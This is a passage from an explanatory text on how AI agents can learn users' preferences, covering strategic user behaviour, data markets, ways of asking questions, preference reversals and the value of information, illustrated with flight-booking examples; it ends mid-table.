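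The effect grows with the length of the relationship. Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, analysed a seller who trades repeatedly with the same buyer and cannot promise not to exploit what the trades reveal. With ten periods in the example, a high-value buyer who accepts a price above $4 gains less than $6 once, and then nothing. Holding out for one period and then buying at $4 nine times would bring a gain of $54. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas explain that, over a very long horizon, the seller ends up always charging the low price, provided that buyers give the next period more than half the weight of the current one. The seller's long purchase histories then contain no information about which customers would have paid more. A long-term contract helps the seller because high-value buyers will agree to pay somewhat more than the low price on average if they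 know that the seller cannot raise the price further after they reveal themselves.

### Listeners who train the music player

A music service has less reason than a shop to exploit what it learns, since it and its listeners both want good recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people adapt their behaviour in this setting too. The researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people for two five-minute sessions and analysed the behaviour of 657. The player chose songs at random whatever the listener did, so differences between groups had to come from what the researchers had told each group.

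Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half were told that the study was about the tastes of the general population. In the first session, everyone behaved as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second session, some participants were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and the rest were told nothing new.

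| What the researchers told participants | Average effect, compared with people who did not hear it |
|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes will count for more | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| Listening time will count for more | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes |
| You will get personal recommendations | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on controls such as pause |

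People who believed that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who believed that listening time mattered rated 6.4. Participants who thought listening time mattered also varied it more from song to song, as they would if they were lingering on favourites, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain why people who heard about likes used the buttons more. It is a less convincing explanation for the group that expected recommendations, because nobody had told them to click on the controls. The promise of recommendations may just have made them pay more attention to the task, but Cen and colleagues also found that the promise had a larger effect on people with more to gain. It added 4.7 likes and dislikes among those who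 used music services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the others.

The researchers also asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. These shares are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied considerably, so the answers themselves are more informative. Some people kept separate accounts or browsed privately so that a friend's link would not affect their recommendations. Others avoided giving a thumbs-up to a song they enjoyed because they did not want a feed full of similar ones.

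A platform can misread its own tests if it ignores that users know they are watched. If a new algorithm makes recommendations worse, users may press "like" more often to steer it back, which raises measured engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement misleads because people's own wishes conflict, but here it would mislead even if everyone knew exactly what they wanted.

### Hiding a taste to protect a feed

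People with unusual tastes have the most reason to adapt their behaviour. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed TikTok users and found that nearly 60% deliberately shaped their feeds. To explain why, they modelled a platform that first commits to a rule for turning viewing histories into recommendations. New users, who know the rule, see a mixture of content and choose what to watch. The platform then recommends one type of content to each user.

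In the paper's main example, the majority and the minority both like most mainstream content, but each group also likes a type of content that the other dislikes. The platform assumes that users like what they watch. A minority user who watches mainstream videos therefore risks looking like a member of the majority and losing niche content later. If minority users care enough about the future, they avoid mainstream videos altogether, although they would enjoy most of them. Haupt and colleagues argue that minority users also watch niche videos they dislike, to show more clearly which group they belong to. Majority users have no reason to change what they watch.

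This happens even though the platform and its users have exactly the same goals. Exaggerating also harms other members of the minority. When they all exaggerate, the platform overestimates how extreme the group's tastes are, and someone with moderate tastes becomes harder to recognise. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, no member of a group that exaggerates would be worse off if the rest of the group stopped.

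Researchers have proposed three remedies. The platform could assume that minorities are larger than they appear in its data, so that it needs less evidence before showing a user niche content. It could promise to ignore users' viewing of universally popular content, which would work like an automatic private mode. Or it could show new users items that they are likely to enjoy but that still help it distinguish between groups. A travel agent program might offer a similar private mode by promising that browsing luxury hotels for fun will not affect what it books.

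Haupt and colleagues also argue that a platform can take explicit feedback, such as a button for "show me less of this", more or less literally. Someone who presses a button does not have to give up a video they would enjoy to send a signal. This is an advantage, but the music experiment suggests that it is not enough. Two participants said they had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they did not like because they wanted more rock or punk. A listener gives up almost nothing by pressing the button, even for a song they dislike.

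### When the platform sells the record

In the cases so far, the company that collects the record also uses it. But a user may behave naturally on a platform they trust, which then sells their data to someone else. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mastercard sells information drawn from cardholders' transactions, and that retailers such as Best Buy and Walmart sell customer data to advertisers. A shop that buys such data can estimate, before a customer's first visit, how much they will pay, and the customer cannot prevent this by deleting the shop's cookies.

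Fallah and colleagues model a market with a user, several platforms and a data buyer. Each platform decides whether to offer its service and how much noise, or random error, to add to the user's data before selling it. The user decides which platforms to join. The platforms then set prices for their data, and the buyer decides what to purchase. With one platform, the user's gain from joining is

$$U = \frac{1}{2} - \alpha\,\frac{\gamma^2}{2+\sigma^2}.$$

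Here ½ is the value of the service, and $\alpha$ is how much the user minds the buyer learning about them. The number $\gamma$ measures how closely the platform's data match what the buyer wants to know, with 1 for a perfect match, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 4, the user's net gain is zero when the variance is 6. The platform chooses 6 because the user would stay away if there were less noise, and more noise would lower the price of the data.

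In the model, the user still gains nothing however many platforms there are. One might expect competition to help because, as Jordan describes, users can look for a platform with better privacy, and a platform that attracts more users collects more data. With two platforms and the same numbers, each adds noise with a variance of only 5. The user gets two services instead of one, but the extra loss of privacy cancels out the extra benefit. The data buyer gains because the platforms' data overlap, so each has to sell for less. Competition may fail to help users partly because a user can join every platform, so the platforms need not compete to be the only one.

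Fallah and colleagues find that banning such sales is best for users only if every platform can cover its costs without selling data. If some platforms cannot, a ban drives them out and users lose their services. When the data are valuable enough to buyers, users do better under a rule that sets a minimum level of noise. They do better still if that rule applies only to platforms that need the income and the others are banned from selling data. As evidence that privacy rules can drive services away, Fallah and colleagues cite research that found the number of new apps fell by half after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation came into force.

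A ban would drive out platforms such as a free travel agent program funded by selling data. But the model measures the user's privacy loss by how much the buyer learns, regardless of how the buyer uses the information. If the buyer is an airline that will use the data to set the user's next fare, letting it learn even slightly more about the user could cost the user more than the service is worth.

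### Who gains from tracking

Tracking can also benefit buyers. In the two-period sale, low-value buyers get the good only because the seller tracks purchases, though the $4 they pay is all it is worth to them. High-value buyers who foresee the tracking pay $14 for two units instead of $20.

Tracking can also benefit more people than that. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $10 and everyone looks ahead. Without tracking, the seller charges $5 in each period. With tracking, the formulas in Fudenberg and Villas-Boas give a price of $3 at first, then $6 for returning customers and $3 for new ones. The 40% of people who buy twice pay $9 instead of $10, and another 30% buy once for $3. Everyone who would have bought without tracking is better off, and the seller's revenue falls from $5 to $4.50 per person.

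Much of this depends on buyers knowing about the tracking. Suppose the values are again $10 and $4, but only 35% of buyers have the high value. Without tracking, the seller does best by charging everyone $4, which brings in $8 per buyer for two units. With tracking that buyers don't know about, the seller brings in 0.35 × $20 + 0.65 × $4 = $9.60 per buyer. High-value buyers then pay $20 instead of $8 for their two units, and low-value buyers get one unit instead of two. Acquisti and Varian show that total welfare falls in cases like this one, because the seller gains less than the buyers lose.

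Competition between sellers can help buyers in a way that competition between data platforms did not. If several firms recognise their own customers, each can use introductory offers to attract its rivals' customers. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas note that a firm may gain from being the only one to track its customers, but industry profits fall when all firms do. They conclude that the overall effect on welfare is ambiguous and depends on the details of the market.

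### Learning from people who adapt

An agent should not assume that every user is acting strategically. More than a quarter of the participants in the music survey reported no strategic behaviour, and one explained that it was easier to be honest. For these users, inferring preferences from behaviour has only its usual problems. An agent that suspected them of hiding their wishes would make new mistakes, such as treating a real preference for cheap flights as a bargaining tactic.

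When people do adapt their behaviour, they often do it to be understood. The music listeners who expected recommendations rated more songs and moved through them faster, which gave the system more to learn from in the same five minutes. This is close to the teaching that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning predicts. A thumbs-up for a Blink-182 song is good evidence that the listener wants more of that kind of music, even though it gives the player little information about the song itself.

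To use such evidence, an agent has to know what the user is trying to achieve and how they think the system works. Another participant in Cen and colleagues' survey described clicking "like" on YouTube videos they disliked, and "dislike" on ones they enjoyed, so that the site would not pigeonhole them. In a log, this person's thumbs-up looks the same as the punk fan's. Recording reactions to more songs or videos would not necessarily reveal the difference. But if the player had asked the punk fan which genre they wanted, they would not have needed to endorse a song they disliked.

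## Choosing the form of the question

An agent that decides to ask its user a question also has to choose how to ask it. The flight question could take at least four forms, each of which requires the user to do something different and can fail in a different way.

| Form | In the flight case | What it asks of the user | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | "Tell me how to choose your flights" | Think of everything that matters and put it into words | The user leaves out something important |
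| Choice between two options | "Would you take this flight or that one?" | Compare two concrete things | The answer covers one pair, and may depend on what stands out in it |
| Rating or price | "What is arriving 12 hours sooner worth to you?" | Turn a preference into a number | The numbers are less reliable than the ranking they imply |
| Conversation led by the model | "What is this trip for?", with follow-ups | Answer one question at a time | The model pursues the wrong subject |

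To illustrate the trouble with written instructions, Ellis and Huang describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out but did not think to mention.

### Describing a preference or showing it

To measure how much people fail to convey in writing, Ellis and Huang recruited US adults online. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a free-form prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to stay on the page for at least a minute. Later they chose from 13 new pairs that resembled the first set. The analysis covers 267 subjects, excluding six whose prompts contained nothing useful and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

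One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a subject's first 13 choices and another received their prompt. Each copy then predicted the subject's 13 new choices. Subjects had reason to take both tasks seriously because a lottery picked by either agent might determine their bonus. The researchers did not tell subjects that they would score the agents against the new choices, so subjects had no reason to make those choices match their prompts.

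| What Claude knew about the subject | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better, so a subject's choice revealed little about them. Two choices from harder pairs were enough to match a whole prompt, as were two choices from pairs designed to expose common inconsistencies.

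The gap of three percentage points between choices and prompts is small, but very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude predicted 65% of the new choices with no information, and prompts added six points to that while choices added nine, so the gap is larger relative to these gains. Claude seems to have used the choices about as well as could be expected, since a standard economic model that estimated each person's dislike of risk from the same 13 choices predicted 75% of the new ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from people choosing inconsistently, but nobody saw exactly the same pair twice, so we can't tell how many.

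Claude's prompts did nearly as well as the choices, which suggests that text can convey the information but people have trouble putting it into words. Subjects wrote 239 characters on average and Claude wrote 1,546. Subjects used words like "highest" and "chance" much more often than Claude, which favoured "expected" and "value". But when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, its prompts did no better than people's own, though it reached 74% when given Claude's prompts.

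Choices had the greatest advantage over prompts for people with more complicated attitudes to risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average of utility) would choose the $30 option in both pairs or the $40 option in both. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such inconsistencies in each subject's first set of choices. Each inconsistency lowered the accuracy of predictions from prompts by 4.1 percentage points and from choices by 2.6. Among subjects with none, there was no significant difference between prompts and choices. A plausible explanation is that inconsistent subjects would have to describe their feelings about certainty as well as money in a prompt, whereas their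 choices reflect both.

Prompts worked better than choices for 28% of subjects, choices worked better for 46%, and the rest did equally well with either. Subjects could not tell which worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang asked them to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, only 56% of those for whom it mattered picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so the problem was that their expectations were inaccurate. An agent therefore shouldn't rely on its user to know which form of question suits them. It could hold back a few of the user's choices and check whether the user's prompt or their other choices predict them better.

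An agent that has both a prompt and a set of choices also needs a rule for when they conflict. For Claude, the prompt and the choices implied different predictions in 25% of cases. Given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicting cases. Ellis and Huang suggest that differences in training explain the gap. Whatever the cause, two users who give the same information to different agents could get different bookings.

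Ellis and Huang call the choices revealed preference, but the experimenters selected every pair, displayed both options with figures such as the average payment, and told subjects that their decisions would guide an agent. The experiment therefore supports asking people to choose over asking them to describe what they want, and does not test surveillance. The test also suited choices, because the agents had to predict more choices of the same type. A written rule such as "never more than one stopover" can cover trips unlike any the user has chosen between.

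### Letting the model lead

A model can also help people describe what they want by asking them about it. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this generative active task elicitation. A language model writes each question in light of the conversation so far, and a model then uses the whole transcript to predict the person's decisions. Li and colleagues express the aim as minimising

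$$\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\, C(s) + \beta\, A(f, \hat f(s))\right].$$

Here $s$ is everything the person has said, and $C$ is the effort of saying it. The function $f$ gives the person's own decisions, $\hat f(s)$ gives the model's, and $A$ measures how much they differ. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much effort matters relative to accuracy.

In preregistered experiments with 388 people, Li and colleagues held the effort roughly constant by allowing up to five minutes and compared the accuracy. Each person took part in one of three tasks:

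- deciding which of 16 online articles they would like to read;
- judging in which of 28 situations it would be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread;
- judging which of 54 strings of text looked like valid email addresses.

Before seeing these test cases, some people wrote a prompt describing their views. Others answered questions from GPT-4, which invented examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open-ended ones. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles as interesting or not. One group saw a random selection and the other saw a selection meant to cover varied subjects.

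GPT-4 then estimated the probability that each person would say yes to each test case. If it put the probability at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues measured how this score improved minute by minute, so a method did better if its score rose sooner.

Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written prompts for articles and email addresses, and did about as well for the moral judgements. They also did better than both ways of labelling real articles. Their advantage for email addresses was partly due to the poor results of written prompts, which made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". By the end of the five minutes, the differences between methods were smaller and not always significant. Questions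 from the model mainly helped GPT-4 make good predictions sooner, and further questions added little after that.

People found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. People who wrote prompts also overestimated how well their prompts covered the important points. In the article task, they rated this coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. For the moral judgements, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

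In the lottery experiment, the model learned more from concrete choices than from descriptions, but in the article task it learned more from answers to open-ended questions than from labelled examples. The two studies differ in many ways, but the most likely reason is that lotteries vary in only a few respects, while articles vary in dozens. As Li and colleagues point out, someone who likes reading about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve. One question could establish which is true, while a few labelled articles might not. For the same reason, a travel agent program might offer a choice between two flights to learn how its user trades money against time, and ask an open question to learn that they are travelling with a baby.

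Models need some constraints when they ask open-ended questions. Li and colleagues first let the model converse freely with people, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or followed the latest reply away from the task. Restricting it to one type of question gave better results. Even then, Mixtral, an open model, tended to keep asking about the first interest a person mentioned. One user said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction and got more than ten questions about it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

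A more capable model does not always interpret what people meant more accurately, though newer models are probably better at keeping to the task. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to the newer GPT-4o, the open-ended questions lost their advantage for email addresses. One person had said that an address did not need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4o used the earlier answer as a reason to predict a rejection, while GPT-4 did not.

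### Putting numbers on preferences

Ratings let a person cover many options with few answers. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested them at the Wharton School, a business school that wanted a better way to allocate places on its courses. Under the proposed mechanism, students report their preferences and receive nearly equal budgets of artificial money. A computer then finds prices at which demand roughly matches the number of places, and buys each student the best schedule they can afford. This requires knowing how each student would rank any schedules they might get.

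Budish and Kessler gave 132 students a list of 25 real courses and ten minutes to rate the ones they wanted from 1 to 100. Students could also add or subtract points for taking two particular courses together. The computer added up the points to rank whole schedules. With five courses to a schedule, 25 ratings are enough to rank 53,130 combinations, though the timetable would rule some of them out. Students then chose the schedule they preferred in each of up to 19 pairs. The researchers treated these choices as the students' true preferences and checked the ratings against them.

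The ratings agreed with 84% of the choices, and with 92% of those where the student strongly preferred one schedule. Three-quarters of the students contradicted their ratings at least once, but mostly by small amounts. The median gap between the two schedules in a contradiction was 38 points, about a third of the value of a favourite course.

Students found it harder to say how much they liked a course than which course they liked more. Suppose one schedule contains a student's 1st, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 9th favourite courses and another contains the 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th. The first is better whatever the exact ratings. But if one has the 1st, 2nd, 8th, 9th and 10th and the other has the 3rd to the 7th, which is better depends on how much more the student likes some courses than others. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in comparisons of this second type, and still 15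 points more common after Budish and Kessler allowed for the fact that these schedules tend to be closer in value. Students also made little use of the option to adjust for combinations of courses, and more than half never used it.

These errors reduced the new mechanism's advantage. According to the ratings, 79 students did better under the new mechanism and 35 under Wharton's existing auction. When the students compared the two schedules directly, 56 consistently preferred the new mechanism's and 42 the auction's. The others received identical schedules or gave inconsistent answers. The new mechanism also led fewer students to envy someone else's schedule. The students had nothing at stake, which may have made them careless, but the results persuaded Wharton to adopt the mechanism in 2013. In its first year, 53% of students called the allocation system effective, compared with 24% in the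 auction's last year.

An agent could similarly use ratings to cut a long list of trips to two or three, then ask the user to choose one. That would use ratings where they are most reliable and leave close decisions to a direct comparison.

### When the question shapes the answer

Budish and Kessler's test assumes that a choice between two schedules shows what a student really prefers. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews decades of evidence that casts doubt on any such standard. In 1973 he and Sarah Lichtenstein published a study of gamblers at a Las Vegas casino, who considered pairs of bets like this one:

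- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. When the gamblers chose between them, about half took the safer bet. Each gambler later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

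This inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at $2.50 and the long shot at $4. They would pay $4 for the long shot, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for $2.50. They would end up $1.50 poorer and without either bet, and could then repeat the same trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some people kept such preferences even though the experimenters could keep taking their money.

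Slovic argues that a question draws people's attention to whatever resembles the answer it calls for. When people have to name a price in dollars, they start from the dollars they could win and do not adjust enough for the odds. Consistent with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% with non-cash prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant meals. The effect does not depend on risk. Offered $1,600 in 18 months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

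Choices also distort preferences, because people tend to pick whichever option is better on the most important point. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, when a user chooses between two flights, whichever of time or money seems more important to them may get more weight than it would if they were setting a price.

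Asking people what they would pay can even give steadier answers than asking them to choose. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports 22 studies of how a question's context affects the answer. In one, only 43% of people chose three macarons in a week over two now, but 88% chose three in 52 weeks over two in 51. Among people who instead said what they would pay for each option, 76% valued the three macarons more in the first case and 88% in the second. The proposed explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere. Asking for prices should therefore help only where the options differ in something that affects market prices, such as quantity. Journey time probably qualifies, since travellers often pay more for a direct flight.

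*The construction of preference* (2006), edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, raises the problem that if equivalent questions produce different rankings, it is unclear in what sense people have a preference before someone asks. The problem applies to behavioural records too, because a website's layout and default settings framed every past booking.

Economists did not accept the findings easily. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' experiments and designed their own to remove them, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This fits a hypothesis associated with Plott, that people start out inconsistent in unfamiliar tasks and discover stable preferences with practice. Ferreira and Gravel describe the evidence for it as mixed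 in *Revealing preference discovery*. If the hypothesis is right, an agent can trust what a weekly commuter tells it about trains more than what a first-time buyer tells it about houses.

*The Synthesis of Preference*, which concerns consumer research, accepts that people often construct preferences but argues that many real-world preferences are stable and that controlled experiments may overstate how much they shift. Li and colleagues also looked for signs that talking to a model had changed people's views, and found none. On each test question, about the same share of people said yes whether they had written a prompt or answered GPT-4's questions. Individuals could still have moved in opposite directions without changing these shares, and writing a prompt might itself have influenced people.

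Another reply accepts the objection and tries to build preferences well. Slovic quotes an earlier paper he wrote with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein on surveys that ask people what the environment is worth to them. It argues that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists" but as architects, who help people build a value they can defend. They would take people through the relevant considerations one at a time before asking for an overall judgement. An agent could similarly set out the fare, the hours and the risk of a missed connection before asking the user to choose.

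This gives whoever designs the questions a lot of influence. Slovic mentions the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that doctors who explain treatments also help construct their patients' preferences, and must do so deliberately but without dominating the patients. A doctor usually has no stake in the answer, but a travel agent program that earns commission on expensive tickets does, and it could always ask about the tiring stopover before mentioning the price.

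### Testing an answer before relying on it

Every form of question influences the answer, but an agent can check whether the answer stays the same when the form changes. The simplest test is to repeat a question later. Budish and Kessler did this by showing students the same two schedules in their first and last comparisons, with left and right swapped. Of the 115 students who had received different schedules from the two mechanisms, 17 answered inconsistently. The students could not say that they liked both schedules equally, so some of the 17 may have been indifferent.

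Under the model of noisy choice, with $\beta$ at 0.02 per dollar and independent answers, a user who values an hour at $15 would give conflicting answers to the $120 question about 36% of the time, and a user who values an hour at $30 less than 2% of the time. A conflict therefore suggests that the options are close in value for this user, in which case choosing the wrong one does little harm.

Agreement between the two answers proves less. Kanwal and Tran review research indicating that people come to value an option more after choosing it, particularly when their preference was weak at first. The second answer may therefore match the first because making the first choice strengthened the preference. Asking again also cannot expose a bias that affects both answers equally, such as wording that makes the stopover sound dreadful each time.

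Reversing the framing can expose that. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. An agent could ask, "Would you pay $120 to arrive 12 hours sooner?" and later, "Would you accept a journey 12 hours longer to save $120?" If the user says no to both, the first answer implies that 12 hours are worth less than $120 to them and the second that they are worth more. The user may be reluctant to give up whatever the question presents as already theirs. Switching between a choice and a price works similarly. A user who says that 12 hours are worth $90 and then picks the direct flight for an extra $120 has contradicted their stated price, much as the casino gamblers did.

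The agent can also show the user what their answer would lead to and ask them to confirm it. Wharton's software did this by listing the ten schedules that a student's ratings currently ranked highest. A student who preferred other schedules, or a different order, could change the ratings. An agent that has inferred that a user values their time at $8 an hour might say, "On your June trip, I would book the stopover. You would save $120 and arrive at three in the morning. Is that what you would want?" The user can answer this even if they have never thought about what an hour is worth to them.

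Economists have studied how people respond when shown that their choices are inconsistent. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people sets of their own choices that conflicted with standard rules of rational choice and let them reconsider. The revised choices were more consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then showed them where their choices broke those rules. Many people changed their choices to fit the rules.

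Some of them may have done so because the experimenter seemed to expect it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that this type of research involves some "preaching", and suggests that some people may break the rules on purpose. A user who pays for a direct flight in May and refuses the same deal in June may have a wedding to attend in May. An agent that treated this as an error and pressed for consistency would get more consistent answers but make a worse booking. It would do better to show the user both answers and ask whether the trips differ.

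These checks take up the user's time, so the agent should save them for contradictions that affect what it does. Suppose a user's answers imply that an hour is worth $7 under one wording and $13 under another. If the direct flight costs only $60 more, the agent can book it because it is worth the extra money at either figure. If it costs $120 more, the two figures lead to different choices, so the agent should ask again.

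## Deciding what to ask next and when to stop

An agent should ask a question, whether its first or a follow-up, only when it expects the answer to improve its decision enough to justify the time and attention the user spends answering. It should stop when no remaining question passes this test. For example, it should not ask again about a booking if the answer could not change what it books.

### What an answer is worth

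Suppose the agent knows only that the user values an hour at between $0 and $30, with every value equally likely. The direct flight again costs $120 more and saves 12 hours. If the agent has to book without asking, it should use the average of $15 an hour and choose the direct flight. The time saved is worth $180 on average, so the expected gain over the cheap flight is $60.

Now suppose the agent first asks, "Is an hour worth more than $10 to you?" Two users in three would say yes. They value an hour at $20 on average, so they gain $120 from the direct flight. The others would say no and get the cheap flight, because the time saved isn't worth the extra fare to them. The expected gain is now two-thirds of $120, or $80, which is $20 more than without the question. The agent should ask it unless the user would pay more than $20 to avoid the interruption.

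The engineer Ronald Howard analysed this quantity in 1966 as the value of information. For a question $q$, it is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_a\left[\max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x) \mid a]\right] - \max_x \mathbb{E}[u(x)].$$

Here $x$ is an option, $u(x)$ is its value to the user, and $a$ is the answer. The first term is the average result if the agent picks the best option after hearing the answer, and the second is the result if it picks now.

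The same uncertainty about the user can make a question worth more on one trip than on another. If the direct flight costs only $60 more, asking whether the user values an hour at more than $5 is worth $5, because booking direct is rarely a mistake. If it costs $180 more, the two flights look equally good on average, and the corresponding question is worth $45. If it costs $360 more, no user in the range would gain from booking direct, so the agent has no reason to ask.

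A fact can also matter a great deal to the user without being worth asking about. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, describe a planning task in which an agent must choose a blend of ingredients for sweets but has an outdated price for glucose syrup. At the true price, the best possible profit is $2,800 rather than $3,250. But the same blend is best at either price, so asking about the price would not help the agent choose.

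The agent still doesn't need to know the exact value of an hour for this trip. Finding it to within $1 by repeatedly halving the range would take five yes-or-no questions, starting with whether an hour is worth more than $15. The user's expected gain from all five would be $79.98, two cents less than from the single question about $10, because the five sometimes leave the agent knowing only that the value is between $9.38 and $10.31.

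These figures assume that the user answers without error. If answers follow the model of noisy choice with $\beta$ at 0.02 per dollar, the question about $10 is worth about $11 instead of $20. Repeating it can then make sense after a "no", when a second, independent answer is worth about $5. After a "yes", a second answer is worth nothing, because the direct flight would still be the better bet even if the user now said "no".

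### How many comparisons a choice needs

Choosing from a longer list also takes fewer questions than describing the user's preferences in full. Suppose there are ten flights and the agent can only ask which of two the user prefers. It can find the favourite with nine comparisons by comparing the winner each time with the next flight. It needs at least nine because each of the other nine has to lose at least once.

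A full ranking takes many more comparisons. Ten flights have 3,628,800 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2,097,152 orders, and the agent needs at least 22 in the worst case.

Both numbers fall sharply if a few features explain the user's preferences. Suppose the user cares only about fare and travel time, and puts a fixed value on each hour. For each pair of flights, the user's preference switches at no more than one hourly value. Ten flights make 45 pairs, so the switching points divide the possible hourly values into at most 46 ranges, each with a single ranking. The agent can find the whole ranking with six comparisons if it always asks about the pair whose switching point is in the middle of those remaining. It can find the favourite with four, since the favourite changes at most nine times as the hourly value rises.

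Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a more general version. They treat each option as a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, one for each feature, and assume that a person prefers options closer to some ideal point. The number of rankings consistent with this assumption grows roughly like $n^{2d}$ for $n$ options, which is far smaller than the number of all possible orders when $n$ is large. An algorithm that uses earlier answers to choose each comparison needs, on average, only slightly more than $d \log n$ comparisons. If it chooses pairs at random, it needs comparisons for almost all pairs.

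Robots can learn in a similar way by asking a person which of two possible movements they prefer. Each answer rules out some of the ways the person might weigh speed, safety and other features. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of a simulated car that drove erratically at first, kept to its lane after 30 questions and avoided collisions after 70.

These savings depend on having the right features, so the agent may do better to ask first what the trip is for.

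### Three rules for picking a question

Value of information is one of three common rules for choosing the next question. It requires the agent to estimate how likely each answer is and how bad a wrong decision would be for the user.

Information gain requires only probabilities. The agent asks whichever question it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. If $\theta$ stands for the user's preferences, and the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, the gain from an answer $a$ is

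$$I(a;\theta) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_a[H(\theta \mid a)].$$

Suppose the value of an hour is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $30. Asking whether it is more than $15 gains one bit of information, while asking whether it is more than $10 gains 0.92 bits. An agent that picks the question with the largest information gain would therefore ask about $15 first. For the $120 choice, however, the answer about $10 is worth $20, and the answer about $15 is worth only $15.

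As Stanford explains, the agent should be uncertain about the answer to a question, but the person should be able to give a clear one. The best question under this rule is therefore not always the one whose answer is hardest to predict. For example, a user may pick either of two nearly identical flights because they hardly care, so the agent learns almost nothing from the choice.

Minimax regret does without probabilities. Craig Boutilier and co-authors developed this approach to elicitation for cases in which the agent knows only the limits of what the user might want. Regret is how much worse off the user is than they would have been with the best option. The agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

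$$\text{MMR}(U) = \min_x \max_{u \in U} \max_{x'} \left[u(x') - u(x)\right],$$

where $U$ is the set of preferences that fit the answers so far. In the flight case, booking direct can cost the user up to $120, if their time is worth nothing to them. Booking the cheap flight can cost them up to $240, if an hour is worth $30. The agent would book direct, with a minimax regret of $120.

*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes an agent that computes the minimax regret, asks a question, narrows the set of possible preferences and computes the regret again. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), the agent stops when the regret falls to an acceptable level. The paper also tests a shortcut in which the agent asks about whichever quantity has the widest range of possible values. The agent can then choose questions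 without computing the regret each time, but the regret falls more slowly.

The three rules can each favour a different question. Suppose the agent has time to ask only one of the questions below. Both flights offer books and films, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it has the wrong date. If it does, changing either ticket later would cost $1,000.

| Question | Uncertainty removed | Expected value | Largest loss it can prevent |
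|---|---|---|---|
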